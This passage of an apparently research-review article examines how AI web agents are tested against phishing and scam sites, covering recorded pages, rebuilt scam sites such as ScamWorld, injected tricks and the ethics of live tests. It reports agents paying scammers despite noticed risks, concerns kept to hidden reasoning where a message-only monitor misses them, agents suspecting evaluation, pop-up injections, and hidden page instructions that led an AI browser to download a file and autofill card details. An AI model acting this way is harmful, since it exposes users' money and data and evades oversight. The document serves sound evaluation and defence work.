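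Most of these tasks are short, and the page's own scripts can handle much of what they require. The researchers also chose websites that they could record, and they note that sites with Cloudflare or other bot blocking often can't be recorded. A scam takes more steps, and the criminals' server controls what comes next.

Suppose a researcher records the Wrenpost page before it disappears. The researcher enters an invented username and password, clicks "Sign in", reaches a page that asks for a card number, and stops. The login page also has a "Continue as guest" button, which the researcher never clicks.

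Two years later, an agent opens the recording. The login page looks right because the file contains everything needed to display it. The agent decides its user doesn't need an account and clicks "Continue as guest". A saved script then requests the guest page, but the replay program finds no such request in its file and returns an error. The agent tells the user that the courier's website seems to be down. The scoring rule, which looks for a submitted password, finds none and records a pass.

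On the live site, the guest button led to a form for entering card details. The agent might have filled it in or become suspicious. We can't tell which from the recording, so the result should count as unknown.

"Sign in" can fail too, even though the researcher clicked it. The request may contain the current time or a session number, so the agent's request won't exactly match the recorded one. A replay program can ignore those parts and return the recorded answer, but then the agent gets the same answer as the researcher, whatever it typed. If the live server asked people to try again after an obviously fake password, the replay can't reproduce that check.

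Agents that behave least like the researcher who made the recording will request the most missing pages, and these distort a score in the same way as dead pages. If an agent requests a missing page on 30 of 100 test items and submits a password on 21 of the other 70, its password submission rate with every page available could be anywhere from 21% to 51%.

Recording more routes narrows the range, but the number of routes grows quickly. With five choices on each page and four pages in a row, there are 5⁴ = 625 routes, and the site may be gone before anyone has tried them all. A team could instead compare the agent's actions with the researcher's, but as *WebPageBench* (2026) points out, this scores the path rather than the outcome.

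### What public archives can supply

Public archives seldom have copies of the missing pages, as Lim and colleagues found when they checked the Wayback Machine. This is likely simply because malicious pages are so short-lived. A crawler that visited an address once a month, at a random moment, would have less than a 1% chance of catching a page that was up for 5.46 hours, the median in Lee and colleagues' data. Even when a copy exists, it may show only the site's harmless content, either because the crawler visited before or after the attack or because the criminals hid the attack from it.

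The Wayback Machine is also a poor place to run an agent. Ishmam and Marino note that clicking through to an unarchived page produces an error, and that request limits prevent large tests. Common Crawl is easier to use in bulk, but Dalton and colleagues point out that its crawler doesn't run scripts, so it misses content that scripts load.

Archives also miss pages whose publishers block crawlers. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that most news sources block Common Crawl's crawler. In a safety benchmark, such blocks mainly affect the harmless pages used as controls. Malicious pages are missing largely because they disappear before they can be saved or are hidden from crawlers, whereas a legitimate publisher may keep a page online for years but refuse to let anyone archive it.

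### The same agents on frozen and live pages

The best comparisons between frozen and live pages involve research agents, which search the web to answer questions. Bosse and colleagues gave agents 89 research tasks, once with the live web and once with a large collection of saved pages, and report that the agents performed comparably in both settings.

The collection was only partly frozen. For each query, the system ran a live Google search, removed every result for which it had no saved copy, and passed the rest to the agent. If Google stops listing a page, the agent can no longer find its saved copy. The team also completed all its runs within two months, so the live web had little time to diverge from the saved copies. The result is good evidence that a fresh copy can stand in for the live web on this kind of task, but weak evidence about an old copy.

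Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, give more detailed numbers. They built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents for questions from BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find obscure facts online. GPT-5's accuracy depended heavily on how it searched:

| What GPT-5 could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search at all | 26.2% |
| Fixed collection with a keyword search tool | 55.9% |
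| Live web through Google's search service | 59.9% |
| Fixed collection with a search tool that matches meaning | 70.1% |

The live score lies between the two frozen ones, so freezing did not push accuracy in a consistent direction. Changing the search tool changed the score by 14 points, more than the gap between the live score and either frozen one. The frozen benchmark has 830 questions, compared with BrowseComp's 1,266. The team dropped 137 because it couldn't save every page those questions relied on, and others because it couldn't find or confirm the evidence.

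These results may not carry over to scams. An encyclopedia article shows much the same text to everyone, but a phishing site can change depending on who visits and what they type. A saved copy loses that behavior, so the gap between frozen and live tests could be much larger for security.

One clear advantage of freezing, for both kinds of test, is that it stops an agent from looking up the answer. FutureSearch, the company behind *Deep Research Bench*, used a frozen collection in summer 2026 to test agents on 2,386 forecasting questions with known outcomes. On the live web, an agent could have searched for what happened. A web agent in a live phishing test could likewise find the page's address on a public blocklist.

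### How frozen attacks age

A saved page stays the same while criminals change their methods. Chen, Kafai and colleagues (2026), in *MemoPhishAgent*, found a sign of this when they tested URLTran, a detector that reads only web addresses. It had the highest accuracy of the detectors they compared on a dataset with phishing pages from 2023, but it caught only 80% of the phishing among suspicious links recently collected from five social media platforms. Many of those links used shorteners or services such as Google Sites, which makes them look like ordinary links.

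Age may not be the main reason, because the source of the pages changed too. The older phishing pages came from OpenPhish, while the newer links came from social media. Either way, a high score on the old pages did not reliably predict a high score on the new ones. Dalton and colleagues plan to release updated versions of PhreshPhish to keep up with such changes.

Publishing a benchmark ages it in a different way, because its pages may end up in training data. Kong and colleagues' defence against disguised links suggests how large this effect could be. They trained a small model on 280 examples, half of them disguised addresses based on the benchmark's shopping scenario and half normal ones. Its average acceptance rate in the other nine scenarios fell from 98% to 17%. Deliberate training like this has a much stronger effect than a few stray copies in a huge training set, but it shows that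 a few hundred examples in the benchmark's style can greatly improve a model's score.

Something similar may have happened with BrowseComp. Without any search tool, GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions and OpenAI's o3 answered 19.5%, while no other model tested got above 8%. Chen, Ma and colleagues suggest that the two OpenAI models may have trained on the questions. The models may instead know more obscure facts. Bosse and colleagues try to prevent the problem by publishing only a sample of their tasks, so outsiders can't check the rest.

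### Comparing models on the same old pages

Defenders of frozen tests can reply that an outdated page is equally outdated for every model, so the better model should still rank higher even if the deception rate no longer predicts what will happen to users.

Using identical pages also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose agent A fails on 60 of 200 saved pages and agent B on 48, a difference of 6 percentage points. If the agents were tested on separate random samples of 200 pages, the 95% margin on that difference would be about ±9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If they were tested on the same 200 pages, and A alone failed on 16 and B alone on 4, the margin would be about ±4 points, and the difference is probably real. A live test can offer this precision only if both agents see the same page in the same state.

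There is some evidence that rankings last. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025), a report on a yearly evaluation of search systems, compared results on copies of the web from March, May and August 2023 and found that the systems' rankings stayed highly correlated. But five months is a short time, and nobody was redesigning the web pages to defeat the search systems, the way criminals redesign phishing pages to evade detectors.

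Rankings are less reliable if some models remember the material. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compares models' scores on BrowseComp with their scores on new questions that the models could not answer from memory. The correlation was 0.53, compared with 0.79 between BrowseComp and a Chinese benchmark that is also fixed. The correlation between rankings differed less, at 0.74 for the new questions and 0.87 for the Chinese benchmark. Models that had benefited most from what they already knew lost that advantage on the new questions.

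The same could happen with saved phishing pages. If agent B's model trained on the 200 pages and agent A's did not, B's lead might reflect memorization rather than caution, and the narrow margin of error would make that lead look more convincing. A team can avoid this by comparing only models whose training ended before the pages became public, but this excludes the newest models, which buyers usually want to know about.

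## Can a rebuilt website stand in for a real scam?

A rebuilt scam site can show whether an agent hands over money or data when the evidence of fraud is on the screen, and it lets different teams run the same test on different agents. It can't show how often the original site would have deceived those agents, because the researchers have to invent parts of the replica. In the Wrenpost recording, the "Continue as guest" button led to an error because nobody pressed it before the site disappeared. In a replica the button works, but the page behind it is the researchers' guess at what the criminals would have shown.

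### From 88,009 reports to 363 websites

For ScamWorld, released in November 2026, Wu and colleagues collected 88,009 web addresses that victims, watchdogs, officials and news outlets had reported as scams. They recovered 9,152 complete pages, about one for every ten addresses, and nearly half (4,334) came from the Wayback Machine. Removing duplicates left 7,878. Two specialists labelled 3,416 of these, and a third settled disagreements. Their labels came from a catalogue of 38 fraud mechanisms, such as guaranteed investment returns or a fee to release a prize.

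An annotator then picked one site per template or campaign, as long as the layout had survived and the site made an identifiable fraudulent claim. The benchmark has 363 scam sites in 26 languages, plus 53 legitimate sites that the team built the same way.

The team included at least five sites for every mechanism, so the benchmark covers a wide variety of scams but overrepresents rare ones compared with the real web. The mix can also make comparisons between subgroups misleading. English-language sites deceived agents in 25% of episodes, against 15% to 22% for other languages, but a third of the English sites were investment scams, compared with 8% of those in other European languages. Within a single type of scam, language made little difference.

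The recovered copies often lacked the checkout or confirmation pages, so the team wrote these with a coding assistant. The team also generated missing images and tested every site by hand and with a web agent.

Many scam sites show no sign of fraud until after the victim has paid. A fake shop can look normal and never send the goods. Wu and colleagues argue that an agent can't be expected to detect what the page does not show, so they gave every site a "key red flag", a visible sign of the fraud that appears before the agent can take the final action. One rental site, for example, asks for a $150 deposit to a private owner and states that the deposit will not count towards the rental. About half of the original pages already contained such a red flag, at least in part. For the rest, the researchers added one based on how that kind of fraud usually works.

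Each task starts on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking the rental. An episode counts as "deceived" if the site's event log records the agent taking the final action, "detected" if the agent held back and warned the user, and "failed" otherwise. A language model judges the warnings. Its labels matched human labels well on a sample of 111 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

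Using the event log made a large difference. In 220 of the 492 deceived episodes, the agent noted a risk specific to that site but went ahead anyway. In 164 of those 220, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its messages, so a monitor reading only the messages would have missed it.

### What the agents did

Wu and colleagues ran six models through the same agent software, with one attempt per task. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which they asked each agent whether the site was legitimate or a scam.

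| Model | Deceived | Detected | Failed | Legitimate tasks completed | Scams identified when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 10% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 4% | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 1% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 3% | 96% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 1% | 100% | 98% |

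GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest deception rate, but it warned users no more often than Claude Haiku 5.5 did. Its lead comes from episodes where it neither took the final action nor warned the user, mostly because of its own limitations. The user's money is just as safe in those episodes, but they are not evidence that Luna is better at spotting fraud.

Agents went ahead more often with payments (28%) than with requests for sensitive details (2%), and the gap remained when they had noticed something wrong. After raising a concern, they went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes but only 3 of 360 sensitive-details episodes. Those that continued despite a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval for a fee the user did not know about.

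The hardest fifth of the 363 scam sites accounted for 67% of the deceptions. Of all the sites, 186 deceived none of the models and 13 deceived all six. A few more or fewer hard sites could therefore make the deception rate on a smaller benchmark much higher or lower.

When asked directly, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier. During ordinary tasks, they had stopped and warned the user in only 75% of episodes. Wu and colleagues point out that the two experiments used different instructions, so an agent may have noticed the problem only because somebody asked it to look. The difference therefore doesn't establish that the agents knew about the fraud during the tasks and paid anyway.

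They also reran some of the models with one thing changed at a time. The table shows the resulting difference in percentage points. A pair is the same model run on the same task with and without the change.

| Change | Deceived | Detected | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence warning added to the request | −24 | +25 | 1,131 |
| Agent told that payments are real and irreversible | −1 | +2 | 1,131 |
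| Web address hidden | +2 | −2 | 966 |
| Fake reviews, seals and team pages removed | +5 | −5 | 237 |
| Access to other websites allowed | +1 | −5 | 80 |

The warning said only that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. It cut deception on payment tasks from 34% to 2%. But Qwen3.8 Flash completed only 49 of the 53 legitimate tasks with the warning, compared with all 53 without it. At those rates, if one site in 100 were a scam, the warning would prevent about two deceptions and block about 75 legitimate tasks per 1,000 visits. Four lost tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the loss of legitimate tasks could easily matter more than the 3-point average drop across the three models suggests.

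In the second row, the average barely moved, but about 12% of the pairs changed outcome. When agents were told that their payments were real, 77 episodes went from deceived to detected and 61 went from detected to deceived. Much of that is probably ordinary variation between runs. A replica keeps the website the same, but the agent can still behave differently each time, so a team that reruns ScamWorld should expect a similar overall rate and different results on many individual sites.

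### What the rebuilding changed

The added red flags are the most important change. The ScamWorld paper describes the benchmark as the only interactive one in its comparison that uses real scam pages. That description is fair for the layouts and much of the wording, but the researchers added the decisive evidence themselves on about half of the sites. These additions probably make agents look safer than they would have been on the original sites, because they give agents a clue that the victims did not have.

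The published counts put a rough limit on the effect. In 817 of the 1,700 detected episodes, the agent stopped before any decisive evidence was on screen, so the red flag can't have been the reason. In the other 883, the agent may have relied on it. If all those agents had gone ahead without it, the deception rate across all six models would have been (492 + 883) / 2,262, or 61%, instead of 22%. The real figure is probably well below 61%, because many of the original pages already had a red flag and some agents would have found other reasons to stop. Wu and colleagues don't give separate rates for the sites with added red flags, which would narrow the range.

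Agents sometimes pay even when evidence of a scam is in front of them, and that finding holds whether the evidence was on the original site or added in the rebuild. The gap between how often agents pay and how often they give up credentials probably holds too. Frauds that become apparent only after the transaction are mostly payment scams, so without the added red flags the payment rate would probably rise and the gap would widen.

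The fake trust signals are a bigger problem for the 97% identification rate. Some of the fabricated reviews, seals and endorsements appear only on the scam sites, so an agent could score well by treating them as signs of a scam without understanding the fraud. When asked for verdicts on a subset of 80 sites, every model cited a fake trust signal for nearly all of them but named the actual fraud mechanism for only 33% to 51%. Real shops also display reviews and seals. If the benchmark's legitimate sites lack comparable ones, the low false alarm rate doesn't show whether agents would distrust an honest shop that has them.

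The results from ordinary tasks depend less on these signals. Removing them raised the deception rate by about 5 points, a difference too small to be conclusive with 237 pairs. If the effect is real, the signals helped agents spot scams.

ScamWorld also leaves out how the agent reached the site. The paper opens with a real case in which the top sponsored result on Google led to a fake ALDI shop selling a television on wheels. According to Google's AI summary on the same results page, ALDI did not sell one at the time. An agent that starts on the shop's page cannot see that summary, which it would have seen if it had searched for the television.

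A ScamWorld deception rate therefore describes only what happens after an agent reaches a scam site. Suppose an agent lands on a scam shop in one of every 200 shopping tasks (an invented figure) and pays in 28% of those cases. Its user would lose money in about one task in 700. An agent that was better at avoiding bad search results could lose money less often, even with a higher ScamWorld rate. The ranking of the six models applies only to the stage that ScamWorld tests, and without a human baseline we don't know whether people would have done better or worse on the same sites.

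### Other ways to build a controlled web

Most replicas copy ordinary websites, and they differ in which parts of the real web they keep. *REAL* (Garg, Caples et al., 2025) has 112 tasks on copies of 11 popular sites, such as Airbnb and Amazon. Prices, availability and dates never change, so every run starts from the same state, and the software scores most actions by comparing the data saved in the browser before and after the task. The best model completed 41% of the tasks. *REAL* is less useful as a security test because agents never meet a CAPTCHA and start logged in, so they don't have to decide whether to trust a login page with their password, the decision the Wrenpost item tests.

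A site's appearance is also easier to copy than its behavior. *WebHarbor* (2026) warns that visually similar replicas may lack correct search, booking or transaction logic. This newer replica project aims to match both.

But appearance alone can change a score. Ishmam and Marino built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different eras of web design, and kept the content and the 231 goals the same. One small model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, worked from screenshots with the clickable elements marked and succeeded on between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version. When it read the HTML instead, its success rate varied by only 7 points.

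Training on one design made this worse. Another small model, Qwen-3 4B, scored 18.8% on the version that represents today's web, but only 9.7% after training on the oldest version. Larger models may cope better, but results on a scam replica with a dated design could partly reflect how familiar an agent is with old websites.

Replicas also usually load without errors, unlike real websites. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) puts a proxy between the agent and existing benchmarks to add faults without changing either. With GPT-4o, simulated network errors cut success on WebArena from 12.4% to 3.7%, and the average number of steps fell from 12.6 to 3.2 because the agent gave up early. In a scam test, giving up early would look like caution, since an agent that quits after three steps seldom reaches the payment page. A team that adds faults to scam sites therefore needs to add the same faults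 to its legitimate sites.

The same proxy can insert attacks. On REAL's 112 tasks, Kara and colleagues added a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and led to an unrelated prank site. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 tasks, and the most resistant of three models clicked it in 97. Some of these clicks may have been attempts to get past the pop-up, which seems to have had no close button. The preferred response was to report that the task could not be done. *StressWeb* (2026) also adds structured disturbances to controlled sites to find where agents become unreliable.

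Yuan and colleagues argue that realism and reproducibility conflict with each other, and that both are hard to scale because live benchmarks and existing replicas take a lot of manual work. Their system, WebForge, uses AI agents to plan and build websites, add pop-ups, cookie prompts and delays, and check that each task can be solved. Of the 1,260 tasks generated, 934 passed that check.

Generating sites produces many reproducible tasks cheaply, but there is weaker evidence that the tasks are realistic. The main experiments compare models on the generated sites, so they can't show whether the scores match those on live sites. For scams, realism also depends on what the generating model learned about fraud in training. ScamWorld partly addresses this by starting from sites that people reported.

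Replicas can also decay. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added 532 tedious tasks to WebArena's simulated sites but left out the map site, partly because location searches had stopped returning results in April 2025. Kara and colleagues dropped the map tasks too, because of setup problems. Some replicas, such as REAL's publicly hosted sites, depend on their makers to keep them online.

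Keeping a benchmark stable also preserves its mistakes, so every rerun repeats them. Miyai and colleagues reviewed the WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed and found wrong answers, ambiguous instructions or faulty scoring in 134 of them, or 20% of all the tasks outside the map site.

### Adding a trick to a live page

A hybrid design keeps the live website and controls only the deceptive part. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to study dark patterns, which are interface tricks that lead people into choices they did not intend, such as a paid extra that is already ticked. When the agent reaches a chosen page, a browser extension inserts the trick into the page's code and records how the agent responds. The change exists only in the tester's browser, so other visitors never see it. The benchmark has 313 tasks and 123 insertions on 55 real websites.

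Guo and colleagues also checked whether their tricks looked real, which Wu and colleagues did not do for their scam sites. They gave 29 people the same kind of shopping tasks, then asked them about the pop-ups and offers they had seen. Twenty-five believed the pop-ups and offers came from the websites themselves. The participants avoided 67.5% of the tricks, and the five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%.

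The hybrid still depends on the live site. Agents never met or responded to the trick in 6.4% to 12.8% of tasks, in some cases because an item was unavailable or a coffee shop had closed for the night. Guo and colleagues excluded those tasks. If a website changes its layout, the extension may no longer recognise the page, and more tasks will have to be excluded. That loss is easier to spot than the loss of a phishing page, as long as later teams also count a missing trick as missing data, not as one the agent avoided.

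The method is limited for phishing because a fake login form inserted into a genuine courier's website would appear under the courier's real address, which removes one of the main clues. The method suits attacks hosted on hacked sites much better. A team could insert the Wrenpost login into its own view of the florist's live website, and the agent would see a courier's password form at the flower shop's address, much as victims did.

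### Do scores on replicas carry over to real sites?

In one of the few direct checks, Miyai and colleagues built 70 chore tasks on real websites and gave them to three models they had also tested on simulated websites.

| Model | 532 simulated tasks | 70 real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

GPT-5 and Gemini each lost about a third of their success rate on real sites, but the ranking of the three models stayed the same. This is some evidence, though weak, that rebuilt sites can rank models correctly. GPT-5 completed 22 of the real tasks and Gemini 17, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only GPT-4o was clearly behind the other two, and almost any test would have shown that.

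The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the two sets contain different tasks, and the real ones may have been harder. Many of the real sites also blocked the agents. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well online shops serve AI agents, points out that a failure on a live site can reflect the agent's limits, the site's restrictions, or both.

These are 2025 results for models that are now well behind the best. Wu and colleagues tested much newer ones but report no matching scores on live scams. The completion figures can't stand in for those scores, because a similar drop could raise or lower a deception rate. An agent that struggles with real checkout pages may fail to pay a scammer, but it may also fail to find the terms that would have warned it. A more informative test would run the same agents on a live scam and its replica on the same day.

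### When the agent suspects a test

An agent might behave differently on a replica if it realises that the site isn't real. Some replicas are easy to recognise. REAL's copies of Airbnb and Amazon are called Staynb and Omnizon, and their addresses begin with "evals-". Some WebForge sites display a special code once the agent has completed the right steps. A local address also looks odd, and any replica of a scam will lack the registration history, search results and outside reviews that a real domain gathers. Its secondary pages may also be thin, because the researchers only needed to write enough for the task.

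Thin content and missing reputation data probably had little effect in ScamWorld, because the agents rarely looked for either. They visited an About, terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 episodes where they were deceived and 88 of the 1,700 where they detected the scam. When Wu and colleagues gave Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash access to a search engine and several site-checking services, neither model used them in 100 episodes. An agent that checks a shop's reputation by default would notice the gaps and could take them as a sign of either a new scam or a test.

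Some agents still suspected that they were being tested. In 70% of its episodes, Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated that it was under evaluation, the highest share of the six models. Wu and colleagues removed every episode in which a model mentioned an evaluation and found that no deception or detection rate changed by more than 8 percentage points. They conclude that the suspicion does not explain their main results.

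That is reasonable for the broad finding that all six models sometimes fall for scams. It is less reassuring for the exact rates, because 8 points is large compared with deception rates of 11% to 35%. Removing 70% of Gemini's scam episodes also leaves only about 113, so its deception rate can be estimated only to within about 8 points either way. The check covers only suspicions that a model wrote down.

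Suspicion could push the results in either direction. A model that expects a test of its caution may become more careful, while one that thinks the money is fake may pay more freely. If the second effect were at work, agents should pay less often once told that payments were real. Deception fell by only 1 point, but the agents may not have believed the statement.

Hiding the web address is a similar check, because the address can reveal that a site is a scam or that it is part of a test. ScamWorld runs its sites locally, but its analysis by domain name suggests that agents saw realistic addresses. Hiding the addresses raised deception by only 2 points, and only 3.2% of the warnings relied on the address alone. Either the address mattered little, or the effects of revealing a scam and revealing a test partly cancelled out.

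Despite this result, addresses may still matter on real scam sites. Every ScamWorld site has a red flag in its content, so the agents seldom needed another clue. On a fake shop whose text looks normal, the address may be the only warning sign. Wu and colleagues also ran both checks only on Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, so the checks don't show how suspicion affects Gemini, the model that voiced it most.

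## When is it acceptable to send an AI agent to a live threat?

A live test is easiest to justify when the team can't answer its question with a saved copy or a replica, the agent has no access to anyone's real data or money, and the team reports the page as soon as the agents have finished with it. Many tests could meet these conditions, because an agent usually needs a page for only a few minutes. Researchers who study how long phishing pages last have a harder choice, since reporting a page may shorten the lifetime they want to measure.

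Security researchers often start from *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a set of ethical principles for computer research funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. It adapts the rules that protect people in medical studies to cover anyone the research could harm, including people who never take part in it. A team therefore has to first identify those people.

### Who can be harmed

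A malicious page may try to install software, which puts the testers' own systems at risk. In *Scamlexity*, the security company Guardio describes a test in which hidden instructions on a page led Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to click a button that downloaded a file. Guardio had built the page and the file was harmless, but a criminal's file could infect the test machine and then others on the same network.

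Other people's data may be at risk too. Guardio also built a fake Walmart shop and sent Comet to it. In some runs, the agent filled in the address and card number saved in the browser and completed the purchase without asking. If a tester repeated this on a real scam with an everyday browser profile, a real person's card details would go to criminals.

An agent can also collect strangers' data, because some phishing sites store stolen passwords in files on the same server. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Take-down Research* (2011), Moore and Clayton describe working out where such files were and gathering 414 responses containing personal information. They had to decide whether they owed the victims a warning, and notified only the banks where they had contacts and could act fast. An agent that explores a site freely could download a similar file before anyone on the team noticed.

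The owner of a hacked site, like the florist in the Wrenpost example, is already a victim, and outsiders can't tell what else the hacked machine does. Moore and Clayton retell a takedown company's story about a phishing page on the machine that ran 911 emergency dispatch for a small West Virginia county, at a time when the usual administrator was in Iraq with the National Guard and the backup administrator was at a funeral. For this reason, the company forbids its staff to change anything on a compromised server, but a web agent that fills in forms and tries upload buttons may write data to one.

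The impersonated company could lose staff time. If criminals try the benchmark's dummy password on Wrenpost's real site, the company's fraud team may investigate an attack on a nonexistent customer.

A test on a live threat harms later victims if it pays the criminals behind the threat or helps them improve their methods. In 2009 the BBC programme *Click* bought access to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to show what criminals could do with it, and critics objected that the BBC had paid criminals. An agent that pays a live scam's redelivery fee also pays criminals, though a smaller amount.

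Publishing the test creates a risk for anyone who downloads its list of working malicious links and opens one by accident. Even checking for cloaking from a home internet connection carries a risk. USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, warns in its 2026 ethics guidelines that crawling questionable sites from home may lead an internet provider to draw false conclusions about the researcher.

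### The argument for live testing

The argument's premises are that testers can't measure real exposure any other way, that a test adds little harm, and that the results protect users.

Cloaking is the best reason to think live pages are necessary. The criminals' server may show a web agent the attack, an error or a page written for language models, and a team can find out which only by opening the live page. That justifies the visit, but it doesn't justify entering a password, because the team can study what the agent does with a login form on a saved copy or on a locally run replica like those in ScamWorld.

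Supporters of live testing can point out that a recording doesn't show what follows a button nobody pressed while it was made, and that the researchers had to invent parts of the replica. These gaps are a good reason to let the agent continue on the live site when the test is about the scam's later steps. If the test is only about whether the agent would submit the password, the tester's browser can log the attempt and block it, so the agent is tested on the real page without sending the password to the criminals.

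A single test visit plausibly adds little harm. Security crawlers already visit reported pages, and one more invented password is unlikely to matter to criminals who are used to receiving junk. Moore and Clayton found that only about half of the responses stored on phishing sites appeared genuine, while the rest were messages to the criminals, mostly abusive.

However, benchmarks involve many visits, and agents are less predictable than crawlers. Six agents making five attempts each on 200 pages would make 6,000 visits. If each visit independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm (an invented figure), the chance of at least one seriously harmful visit would be 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 45%.

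A team can reduce its exposure by visiting fewer pages. For an agent that fails on about 30% of pages, testing 81 pages gives a 95% margin of error of 10 percentage points, while a margin of 5 points takes 323 pages. The team has to decide whether the extra precision is worth four times the exposure. USENIX expects researchers to reduce even small risks by scaling experiments down and by considering other methods, including more difficult ones. It adds that an experiment isn't justified just because a similar one has been done before.

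*The Menlo Report* allows research that carries some risk. In one of its examples, a researcher runs live malware and might accidentally infect other computers. The researcher should weigh that risk against the dangers users face every day and the value of understanding the malware. But the researcher is responsible for identifying the risks, rather than leaving that to reviewers.

The remaining premise, that the results protect users, is hardest to defend when nobody acts on them. A live deception rate describes pages that may be gone within days, so its value as a warning fades. Detailed results can also help criminals. Moore and Clayton's 2007 phishing study found that criminals were running more servers in parallel than they needed, which made their sites easier to detect. Moore and Clayton deliberately did not spell out that the extra servers were unnecessary, and the criminals kept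 using them. A ranking of which scams fool which agent could be just as useful to criminals as that information.

However, a team can send the details privately to a company able to fix the problem and publish only the overall rates. This makes the premise much stronger for a test that includes a plan for getting the problem fixed than for a one-off demonstration. It also means that, before visiting any live pages, the team should know who will receive the findings.

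### Consent, deception and the duty to report

Researchers normally need informed consent from people they interact with or whose private information they collect. US federal rules, which *The Menlo Report* follows, let an ethics board waive consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the researchers inform the subjects afterwards where appropriate.

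In the Wrenpost example, asking the criminals for consent would defeat the test. Asking the florist would probably end it, because a florist who learns about the planted page will want it removed. The team might still get the consent requirement waived and tell the florist after the visit, but only if the risk is minimal. That would be hard to argue if the agent can upload files to the florist's server or holds a real customer's details.

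The standard for deception depends on who is deceived. *The Menlo Report* accepts that research on crime often involves deception, and that requests to skip both consent and debriefing may be relatively common. This makes an invented name on a phishing form easier to defend than deceiving honest people. USENIX says participants should generally receive an explanation afterwards, even if the deception was mild.

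Moore and Clayton apply a similar standard to the people who remove malicious pages. They consider fabricated reports "usually unethical" because such reports waste the time of people who already struggle to keep up with genuine ones. In 2003, for example, an Oxford group posted an extract from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on British and American websites, then falsely told the hosting companies that it was still in copyright. The British company removed it, while the American one asked for the declaration that US law requires.

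In their own 2007 study, Moore and Clayton faced the duty to report phishing pages. Some pages stayed up for weeks while people kept visiting them, but the researchers mostly did not tell the banks. Reporting the pages would have shortened the lifespans that the study was measuring. The researchers also had no easy way to find the right contacts at several hundred banks, and their agreements with the companies that supplied the addresses prohibited sharing those addresses.

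They later found that bank phishing sites came down in about four hours when the banks knew about them and four days when the banks did not. Not reporting a site can therefore do harm, although the comparison doesn't prove that a report from the researchers would have made up the whole difference. They recommend not interfering during data collection and helping once the conclusions are clear. They compare this to a clinical trial, which doctors can and should stop early when one treatment is clearly better.

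Testing agents is a weaker reason for such a delay. A team can send all its agents to the page at once, save a snapshot and report the page within the hour. It can test later agents on the snapshot. Keeping the page online to test them there would put real customers at risk for a comparison that the criminals could spoil anyway by changing the page.

Reporting can even be part of the method. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) studied phishing pages that evade blocklists. They examined 4,393 phishing URLs, reported those not yet blocked, and kept only the ones still unblocked about two hours later. They could then study the remaining 183 pages without having hidden them from defenders. They also note that a blocklisting delay of about three hours can mean up to 20% more victims.

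A page from a public feed may still need to be reported. Lee and colleagues found very little overlap between blocklists, so a page on one list may be unknown to the company it imitates, the hosting provider or the owner of the hacked site.

### What the conferences require

The main security conferences refer authors to *The Menlo Report* but differ in what they require. For its 2026 conference, USENIX required an ethics appendix and expected authors to describe the possible harm to everyone affected, from both the experiment and its publication. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes the appendix optional for 2027, but strongly encourages it and lets reviewers reject a paper on ethical grounds.

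The 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires every author to complete an ethics field. Authors who experiment on other people's live systems should explain how they limited the harm, including wasted employee time and confusion among the systems' owners. The 2027 NDSS Symposium, another leading conference, makes the ethics section optional but can still reject a paper that deals inadequately with ethical concerns, whatever its scientific merit.

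These rules leave much to the judgment of authors and reviewers. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) notes that both researchers and conferences have found that the ethical discussion in security papers is often insufficient. The rules don't apply to a company that publishes a test on its own website.

### One live phishing page and 2,380 harmless ones

Guardio's best-known live test began with an email from a new ProtonMail address, supposedly from an investment manager at Wells Fargo. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days and that Google Safe Browsing had not flagged. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank and opened the link. It then prompted the user to enter their credentials and helped fill in the form. iTnews reported that Comet had filled in the credentials automatically, which goes further than Guardio's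 own account.

Guardio doesn't say how many times it ran the test, what credentials it used or whether it reported the page. Without a count of runs, the result shows that Comet can treat a phishing page as legitimate, but not how often it does. Guardio reports no harm to outsiders, but it doesn't describe checking for any.

The live page added little to the finding. Guardio could have shown Comet's trust in the fake login on a saved copy, and a person could have checked whether Safe Browsing blocked the original. In the more serious failure, Comet sent card details to a fake shop, but Guardio had built that site, so no criminals were involved. However, Comet refused or handed over to the user in some of Guardio's runs, and it would not check out with payment details when iTnews tried online purchases.

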